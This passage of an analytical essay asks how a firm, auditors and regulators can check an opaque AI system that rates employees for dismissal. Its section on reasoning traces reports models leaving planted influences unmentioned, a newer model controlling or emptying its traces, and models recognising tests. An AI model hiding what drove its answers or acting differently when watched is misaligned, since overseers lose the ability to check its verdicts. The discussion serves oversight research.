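| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two hints mentioned least often in the traces are the ones most like the contents of a personnel file. The earlier answer resembles last year's rating, and the professor's opinion resembles a director's. The firm could plant a rating or an opinion in copies of its files, but it should run each version several times. Young ran each version only once, so some of the switches may have been due to chance.

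The 69.7% also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main method had an AI judge decide whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave 82.6%. For one model, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9% respectively. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A vendor that advertises a faithful trace should say how it measured faithfulness.

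By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss the professor. In either case, an employee who sees only the final answer will learn less than a reviewer who can read the trace.

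Suppose medical leave influences 25 of the firm's 500 dismissals, and the trace mentions it in 40% of those cases. Reading every trace would uncover ten of them. Leave would also have influenced 15 of the other 490 dismissals, so when a trace doesn't mention leave, the chance that it influenced the dismissal falls only from 5% to about 3%. Finding the ten cases is well worth doing, but the firm cannot assume that leave played no part in the rest.

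Testers can also look for unfaithful traces without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes cases where a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, using a different line of reasoning each time. The firm could ask in one session whether Ruth did better work than Daniel, and in another whether Daniel did better than Ruth. If the system answers yes both times and argues well for each, its arguments probably did not decide the answers. Models trained to reason in writing were more faithful on these tests than other models, but not entirely faithful.

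### A newer model with less informative traces

A more capable model's traces can be harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task, and a second model reads its reasoning trace and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced it. The score reflects both how often the second model detects an influence and how often it correctly finds none. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, and some traces were almost empty.

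In some tests, longer traces still did not disclose what had influenced the answer. In one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the planted information changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent reason for them. But Astra's final answers to these questions disclosed the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a reviewer should probably read the answer as well as the trace.

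Astra can also control what it writes in the trace much better than earlier models. OpenAI told models to follow instructions in their traces, such as avoiding certain words. For traces of roughly 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about the question in its trace. Astra wrote about sunlight, a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then gave the correct answer.

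This matters even if nobody intends to deceive. A vendor worried about lawsuits might instruct its judge system never to mention medical leave. The better the system controls its trace, the less a reader can infer about whether leave affected the verdict from the fact that the trace doesn't mention it.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside ordinary, unrelated text. But Astra needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks it can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI also stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra overall respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor.

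Astra's design also drew criticism. It uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly, so part of the computation never appears as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its trace, but has not found the cause.

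### Looking inside the model

If the text is unreliable, a specialist can examine the computation that produced it. Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal state into a list of words.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, h, and the last layer's list determines what the model writes next. The lens works in four steps:

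1. Choose a middle layer ℓ and calculate how a tiny change in its numbers would alter the last layer's numbers, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ that describes the usual effect of that layer on what the model writes, rather than its effect in one text.
3. Multiply the state to be read by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply W, the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for words:

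   lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

4. Sort the scores. The words at the top are those that this internal state would, on average, dispose the model to write, now or later.

The lens showed "spider" for a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

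A word in the list might have nothing to do with the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the internal state corresponding to "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the answer matching the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Such tests are better evidence of what caused an answer than anything a model writes about itself.

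A firm with full access to its system could use the method to check whether "pregnancy" or "illness" appears while the system reads a file, and whether removing that concept changes the verdict. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model deliberately trained to please biased graders, so it can reveal influences that a model doesn't mention.

Most of the model remains unexplained, however, because the part of its internal state that the lens describes never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in that state. The model relied heavily on this part to answer questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, but other tasks did not depend on it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage and asked it for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage,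 it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during that task too.

A judge system might respond to fluent English in the same automatic way and mark down foreign employees. The lens might then show no word for this, or show one that plays no part in the verdict. The lens also lists only single tokens, doesn't show how they relate, and is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring it would be enough to detect every harmful plan.

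Other methods of inspection raise a similar problem. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against making such understanding the condition for using a system. It cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and detecting them in its output. A system can contain information and fail to act on it. Finding evidence of a woman's good work inside the judge system therefore would not show that the verdict took it into account.

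### Short explanations and what they omit

Better inspection would not solve the problem in Yampolskiy's lending example, where any explanation short enough to follow is inexact. Suppose a file contains 20 yes-or-no facts. There are about a million possible files, and a rule must pass or fail each one, so there are about 2^1,000,000 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters can hold exact statements of at most about 2^24,000 different rules, so almost all rules are too complicated to state exactly on a page.

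The part of the reasoning that an explanation omits can decide the case. Suppose a system considers 100 facts, gives each the same weight, and fails anyone with more than 50 against them. A woman has 51 against her. An explanation that names the two most obvious leaves out 49, and if the system got any of those wrong, she should have passed.

But this verdict has a short, exact explanation, which is that 51 facts count against her and the limit is 50. The rule is easy to understand, although checking the 51 facts takes time. The counting argument applies to rules in general, and a useful rule for judging people may have regularities that most rules lack. If the system weighted each fact differently depending on all the others, there might be no short, exact explanation. Yampolskiy notes that anyone could in principle rewrite a neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, and that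 people could read every line without understanding the whole.

How long an explanation must be also depends on what the reader already knows. A chess player understands "the knight is pinned", but a beginner would need several sentences. So people might follow more of a system's reasoning if they could learn some of its concepts.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for patterns associated with its choice of moves, and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that seemed rare in human chess. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

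This is good evidence that people can learn some of what an opaque system has learned, and it weakens any claim that they can never understand superhuman reasoning. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. They were also among the best players in the world, so a beginner might have learned nothing from the same positions. Learning some of AlphaZero's concepts also did not let anyone trace all the calculations behind a move.

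The study also measured success by whether the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves. This is reasonable in chess, because the program had shown its strength by winning games. If the firm's managers studied the judge system's verdicts in the same way, they would learn to agree with it and would pick up its mistakes as readily as its insights.

### Help or persuasion

An explanation helps people check verdicts only if they reject more wrong verdicts after reading it. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

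Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. A 2024 study by Wen and others, cited by Konrad and colleagues, found this effect on complicated reading questions and programming tasks. One would expect this if evaluators sometimes reward a good argument for a wrong answer.

In a recent experiment by Carro and colleagues, a single AI adviser without an opponent did not make people more accurate, which gives little reason to think that better models have solved the problem. But those advisers had to argue for whatever position they were assigned, so the result may understate how much people would benefit from a system that explains its own verdicts.

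A firm could easily conclude that explanations help its reviewers catch errors when they only persuade the reviewers to accept more verdicts. Suppose 95% of its system's verdicts are right. Without explanations, reviewers accept 80% of the right verdicts and reject 50% of the wrong ones, so they make the correct decision 78.5% of the time. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right verdicts but reject only 40% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises to 87.5%, although they miss more of the system's errors. The firm should therefore run a trial that includes files with verdicts known to be wrong, show explanations to a random half of the reviewers, and count how many of the wrong verdicts each half catches.

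Yampolskiy also worries that a very capable system could tailor its explanations to a particular reader's limitations. Even without deliberate tailoring, explanations will become more convincing, but not necessarily more faithful, if a vendor revises them whenever customers complain that they are unconvincing.

### Rules that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that for important decisions people should use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, rather than opaque models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use it in place of the model.

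Rudin argues that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. In one of her examples, a few rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that can draw on more than 100 facts about a person.

Her argument seems strong for the deadlines, pricing errors and sales in a personnel file. An elaborate model may find little more in these than a short rule does, and some of what it finds may reflect the supervisors' habits. The argument is weaker for 20,000 messages, because a simple rule cannot read them, and a count of messages or polite phrases would miss most of what makes someone a good colleague.

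The firm could combine the two. A language model would search the messages and fill in a form that lists, for example, each time someone covered a colleague's shift, with the date and a quotation. A published table of points would then turn the form into a verdict. Reviewers could check the entries and the arithmetic without knowing how the model found the messages, and the employee could add occasions it had missed. But the form would leave out any kind of contribution that nobody had thought to include, and a fixed table might handle unusual combinations badly.

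Suppose an opaque system gets 20 of the 500 dismissals wrong and the readable rule gets 30 wrong. Ten more people then wrongly lose their jobs under the readable rule, at least at first. If half of those 30 can show which entry was mistaken and get the decision reversed, 15 wrongful dismissals remain. If only one in five of the 20 people wrongly dismissed by the opaque system can do the same, 16 remain. The firm would also have trouble proving that the opaque system was better, since a difference of ten errors in one year could easily be chance.

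Another drawback of a readable rule is that employees can tailor their work to it. If covering a shift earns two points and quietly fixing a colleague's spreadsheet earns none, employees will cover more shifts and fix fewer spreadsheets.

Yampolskiy objects that restricting an AI system to decisions it can explain means accepting worse decisions. The objection is serious where the opaque system is much better. If checked cases showed that an opaque system could identify dangerous surgeons whom every readable rule missed, a hospital that insisted on a readable rule would put its patients at risk.

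## Audits and licensing by outsiders

Until now the firm has checked its judge system itself or relied on the vendor. Neither is neutral, since the firm has already dismissed 500 people based on the system's judgments and the vendor wants to sell it again next year. In an audit, an outsider examines the system against stated criteria. The outsider can't follow the system's reasoning any better than the managers can, but has less reason to want a particular result.

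### What an auditor does

Auditors first set the scope of an audit, meaning the exact question they will answer. For example, they might ask whether the system misapplied the firm's written standard in more than one in 100 of this year's dismissals of office staff. This is better than asking "Is the system accurate?" because it specifies the people, the criterion and the limit. It also makes clear what a good result would not show, such as how the system judges drivers or whether the standard is sensible.

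A narrow scope matters because AI systems can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex managerial task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't.

The auditor then agrees on access with the firm and the vendor. She should draw the sample herself from the full list of verdicts, because a vendor that picks the files can leave out unfavorable ones. She could then have a panel judge the sampled files blind and count the system's errors, submit altered copies and count contradictory verdicts, or compare how often men and women get promoted. Comparing promotion rates takes the least work, because nobody has to find out which verdicts were right.

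The auditor's report should state what she could not examine. If the vendor refused to disclose whose ratings it used to train the system and the report leaves this out, a reader may assume that the auditor looked at them and found nothing wrong. The result also goes out of date, so she has to repeat the audit when the vendor changes the system or the firm applies it to new jobs.

### How much the auditor may see

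Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's output for any file she submits | Run test files, and search for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Search more efficiently |
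| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and internal activity | Calculate which changes to a file would affect the verdict most, study internal representations, retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to its source, and test what the developer neglected |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system, because documents alone give no concrete evidence about it. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but think they are too weak on their own. The auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible files, and will tend to try the ones she thinks of. A developer who knows her tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying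 fault.

They illustrate what white-box access adds with an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. Queries only let her collect examples of its answers, but white-box access also lets her train a small program to identify a user's politics from the model's internal representations. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence than the examples alone that the user's politics don't affect the answers.

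The firm's auditor could try this with medical leave. If a file mentions the leave, the program would almost certainly detect it, but that wouldn't show that the leave affected the verdict. A more interesting test would be to delete every mention of leave and see whether the program still detects it, perhaps from the gap in someone's messages. If so, deleting the mentions does not hide the leave from the system.

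Even an auditor with access to the entire model may not know how the vendor built it. If she learns that the training data came from a company whose managers disliked working from home, she knows to check the model's ratings of remote employees first. The vendor's test results would show her what it has already checked and how it responded to poor results.

Vendors worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run analyses through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the vendor's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues also say a vendor's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. These answers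 seem good enough for a system that decides whether people keep their jobs, though designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

More access still doesn't tell an auditor which verdicts are correct. An auditor who has everything in the table must use their own judgment to decide whether a quiet man "contributes to the team", just as the firm's panel must.

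### Whether the audited system is the one in use

A vendor could submit one system to the auditor and run another for its customers. This could happen without fraud if, for example, the vendor updated the model after the audit, rewrote the model's instructions, or switched to a cheaper setting.

The auditor can guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. If anybody alters the file, its hash changes. She records the hashes of everything that affects the verdicts, including the weights, instructions, settings and cut-off, and keeps a sealed copy of the system. The firm then logs the hashes with each verdict.

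Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a stricter kind of log for AI outputs that come with a machine-checkable proof. Before acting on an output, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the output, the proof, the version of the proof checker and the time, in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. Nobody can then quietly substitute a better justification after a complaint. The ledger records the version of the proof checker but not that of the AI model, so the firm would have to add the model's hash. The method also doesn't establish that the input was genuine, so if somebody had tampered with an employee's file beforehand, the ledger would preserve a verdict based on the altered file.

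A log can be false too, so the auditor should rerun the files behind some of the firm's issued verdicts through her sealed copy. Suppose two runs of the copy give the same verdict on 99% of files, but the copy's verdicts match only 93% of those the firm issued. Then either the firm used a different system or somebody has changed the files.

Even the right version may behave differently if it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and others in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this. The auditor should therefore mix her test files with real ones and send them through the firm's ordinary channel.

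### New York City's bias audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law would not cover the firm's dismissals, but it would apply if the firm let the judge system largely decide promotions in the city.

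The main measurement is the impact ratio, defined in the rule text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the firm considers 1,000 women and 1,000 men for promotion, and the system selects 200 of the women and 300 of the men. The impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. To reach 0.8, the system would have had to select 240 women. For tools that give scores, a similar ratio compares "scoring rates".

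The ratio measures how equally the system selects people from different groups, not whether the selections are correct. Suppose 200 of the women and 300 of the men deserved promotion, and the system promoted exactly those 500 people. It made no mistakes, but its ratio is 0.67. A system that promoted 250 women and 250 men by drawing lots would have a ratio of 1, but on average it would get 750 of the 2,000 verdicts wrong, by promoting 375 people who didn't deserve it and passing over 375 who did.

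A low ratio, such as 0.67, is still worth investigating. The standard may be unfair to women, or the records may leave out work that women do more of. An auditor can't tell from the ratio alone whether either is true.

The formula would also be a poor way to check dismissals. Suppose half of the firm's 10,000 employees are women, and the system dismisses 400 women and 100 men. If the auditor counts the people who keep their jobs as selected, the selection rates are 92% for women and 98% for men. The ratio is 0.94, which is above 0.8 even though the system dismisses women four times as often as men.

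The rules about data also limit these audits. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit covering the whole firm, such a group could include up to 199 people. Auditors don't have to calculate a ratio for people who took medical leave, however many there are.

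Employers that use the same vendor's tool can also pool their data. If one employer promotes 30% of its men and 15% of its women, and another of the same size and make-up does the reverse, the ratio of men's to women's promotion rates in the pooled data is 1.

### What happened when the law took effect

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits in autumn 2023, a few months after New York City began to enforce the law. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's websites and job listings, as a keen applicant might. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

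Wright and colleagues say that nobody can tell how many employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets this test, so two employers could use the same software and reach different answers without either publishing its reasons. An employer without a published audit may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

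Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate that rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking.

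Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could help somebody sue the employer under other discrimination laws. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and a lawsuit can cost much more. The study's sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

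The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

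The department relied mainly on complaints, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line to complain, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. As with the firm's wrongful dismissals, the small number of known violations is little evidence of how many there were.

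Timko and Schmidt, whose company sells bias audits, report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it dependent on complaints. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the problems the Comptroller had identified. I find this hard to defend, because the department cited a lack of evidence while declining to look for it.

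Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's Local Law 144, but Cunningham and Witt explain that it requires notices and no bias audits. Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias tests when somebody sues.

### A register of auditors

In September 2026, California enacted AB 1405 to regulate AI auditors (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). The state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

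An auditor may not examine a system that she helped to design or operate. She may not seek a job with the client during the audit, and her employer may not assign her to the audit if, within the past 12 months, she held a responsible role at the client in the subject being audited. Her report must give the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe any important gaps in her access. She must keep the evidence for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving her a chance to respond. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting some of these requirements.

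This deals with several of New York's weaknesses. An auditor who had seen only the vendor's summary statistics would have to disclose that. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish it, so a firm with a bad result could still keep it private.

The client still chooses and pays the auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay is not by itself a conflict of interest, a rule that is necessary if clients are to pay for audits at all. But Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found fabricated data from both regulated companies and third-party auditors. A public body could reduce the temptation to favor clients by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

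Registration also doesn't show that an auditor is good at her work. She must describe her methods and give a basis for any claim that they are accurate, but the law doesn't require her to pass an examination, and the register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it. She must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but it isn't clear that any are available for judging whether an AI system recognises good teamwork.

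A companion law, SB 813, may help fill this gap. Ramos reports that the governor signed it on the same day, creating a framework for independent audits. Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that a new commission would write minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety.

The definition of a covered audit matters most for the firm. A covered audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that the firm keeps records, trains its reviewers and notifies its staff without checking whether any dismissal was correct.

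### The case for licensing what nobody understands

Konrad and colleagues think people place too much importance on understanding how an AI system works. Society lets surgeons operate without knowing how their brains reach decisions. It relies on training, examinations and supervised practice, then monitors results, holds surgeons liable for malpractice, and withdraws their licences if necessary. In the authors' view, an institution can authorise an opaque AI system for a particular use in much the same way, and demanding to understand its mechanism would hold it to a standard that people don't have to meet.

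They propose six components that an authorised use must have. The right-hand column gives examples of what the firm might need:

| Component | Question | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the actual use is within the authorised purpose? | Logs showing that managers use the system only for jobs on which somebody has tested it |
| Verifier strength | Can anybody check the outputs? | A panel that judges sampled files blind |
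| Monitoring maturity | Would anybody notice failures and changes after release? | A new sample every year and after every update |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | A director who answers for wrongful dismissals |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A route for complaints, with published response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set conditions for withdrawing the system? | A limit on errors, and someone with the power to act on it |

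Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest score:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If the firm has everything except a way to withdraw the system, its average score would be 0.83, but its minimum would be 0, so it may not use the system. This is sensible because even excellent monitoring doesn't help a dismissed employee if nobody has the authority to act on the findings.

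A revocation rule needs an error threshold set in advance. Suppose the firm tolerates one wrong dismissal in 100, has a panel check 299 dismissals a year, and suspends the system if the panel finds eight or more errors. If each dismissal has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the firm has only about a 1% chance each year of suspending a system that meets its standard. If each dismissal has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of suspension is about 98%.

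The minimum rule strictly requires each component to exist but is not strict about its quality, so a careful panel and a mediocre one could both score 1. Six scores of 1 also don't give an error rate. Konrad and colleagues accept part of this, saying that a passing result only permits an institution to consider using the system.

They also informally grade existing regimes as high, medium or low on each component. They rate employment, as represented by Local Law 144 and state AI laws, high for domain coverage, low for revocation and medium for everything else. The medium for contestability looks generous, since they also write that a rejected applicant has no meaningful way to appeal under Local Law 144.

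Medicine gets a low rating for monitoring. They cite a review in which only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the American regulator, or 9%, had a prospective study planned or under way to follow them after they went on sale. Under the minimum rule, the lack of such monitoring should have blocked the other 630. This doesn't refute the proposal, but it means the surgeon's own field often falls short of it when licensing software.

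The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered its mechanism. Plausible theories have also sometimes led doctors to use harmful treatments. London concludes that for medical AI, tested accuracy on a specific task matters more than an explanation.

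In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek treat opacity as a matter of steps nobody can survey. They defend a more general view called "computational reliabilism". On this view, a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't follow the process. They list four sources of evidence for reliability: testing the program and comparing its results with the world, checking that the results hold up when assumptions change, earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

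I think they are right that justified belief doesn't require understanding. People reasonably trust their memories without knowing how memory works. But a manager who accepts this still needs evidence that the judge system is reliable, and the four sources are weaker for personnel decisions than for physics. An engineer can compare a simulated bridge with a real one, but the firm has no similar measurement of who deserved to keep their job, and its experts are supervisors who often disagree.

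Reliabilism also faces the generality problem. The process behind a verdict can be described in many ways, and its reliability can depend on the description. Suppose the system is right about 99% of employees but only 80% of those who took medical leave. If it gives a failing review to a woman who took leave, the manager could say that the verdict came from a 99% reliable process or from an 80% reliable one. Philosophers disagree about how to choose. A practical answer is to use the narrowest group for which there is enough evidence, but evidence quickly becomes scarce as the groups get smaller.

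Another objection is that people are owed more than reliability. In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a decision can be the best available statistically and still be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. He accepts that human institutions have always been opaque too, but says that people can question a flawed human judgement and get it overturned. His objection applies more to an employer who thinks a low error rate is enough than to Konrad and colleagues, whose rule also requires reasons, an appeal and a responsible party.

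### Is a judge system like a surgeon?

Licensing surgeons works partly because people can often see the results. Hospitals can compare deaths and infections, although a surgeon who accepts the hardest cases may lose more patients than a worse colleague. A wrongful dismissal rarely has such a visible result, so a licensing body would also have to require the firm to look for errors, for example by blind re-rating.

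Surgeons' mistakes are also mostly independent of one another. Suppose the firm has 100 managers, each of whom judges 100 people, including 20 who work from home. Each manager independently has a 5% chance of being unable to recognise good work done at home. On average, five managers will have this problem, and it will affect 100 people. The chance that it affects more than 300 is below one in 10,000.

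If one judge system replaces the managers and has the same 5% chance of the same blind spot, the average number of people affected is still 100, but either none or all 2,000 home workers are affected at once. If other employers buy the same system, those who lose their jobs may be judged the same way when they apply elsewhere. The workers suing Meta allege something similar. The court filing quoted by ITPro describes one set of internal AI systems that ranked staff for the layoffs, though Meta says people made the decisions.

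A judge system resembles a drug more than a surgeon because the same defect affects everyone exposed to it. For this reason, regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale and can order it off the market. London's example of aspirin may therefore be a better precedent, but a judge system, unlike aspirin, changes with updates. Its licence would have to lapse, or at least trigger new tests, with each new version.

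Shared errors are easier for an auditor to find. If the system misjudges home workers everywhere, a panel that checks its judgments of 100 of them will probably notice, and the vendor can correct the fault for everybody. To find the same fault among 100 managers, the panel would have to check each manager separately. This makes outside audits more worthwhile for AI systems than for people, provided the auditor thinks to check home workers.

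Revoking the licence is harder, though. A hospital that suspends a surgeon can give the operations to other surgeons, but a firm that suspends its only judge system needs managers who can still judge their staff. After several years of accepting the system's verdicts, those managers may be out of practice. The firm could keep them in practice by having them judge a random tenth of the staff each year without seeing the system's verdicts. This would also provide some of the blind ratings that an auditor needs.

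## Human review and appeal

An auditor looks at a sample of verdicts, but an employee who is about to lose her job wants somebody to look at hers. On 30 September 2026 the governor of California signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which will give employees in the state something close to this from 1 July 2027. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), has three main rules for discipline and dismissal:

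- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system.
- An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must have a human corroborate the decision.
- If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

The Act covers any process derived from AI, machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. The firm's judge system would plainly count. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how a review could help. A system reads time cards and flags a worker for chronic absenteeism, but the reviewer opens her file and finds she is on protected leave. The employer may not then use the flag against her.

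### What corroboration means when nobody can follow the verdict

The Act doesn't require the reviewer to follow the system's reasoning. She may look for support in supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, or she may use only the data that the system used. In June 2026 the bill still required her to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), but the final text omits that phrase.

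It is also unclear how much of a verdict the reviewer has to corroborate. For the woman who missed nine of her 40 deadlines and trained three colleagues, the reviewer can confirm the nine dates and the arithmetic, but perhaps not the system's conclusion that the training doesn't make up for the shortfall. The Act defines "output" to include both data and conclusions, but it doesn't define "corroborate". An employer who reads the Act leniently might stop at the nine dates. A law firm writing in the National Law Review reads it more strictly and says an employer may not use output that a reviewer cannot independently verify or corroborate.

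Read strictly, California's Act requires an employer to discard a verdict that depends on something the reviewer cannot see, even if the system was right. California has thus chosen one side of the dilemma that Evans and colleagues described. The Act still lets a manager dismiss the same person for his own reasons, as long as he doesn't use the system's output.

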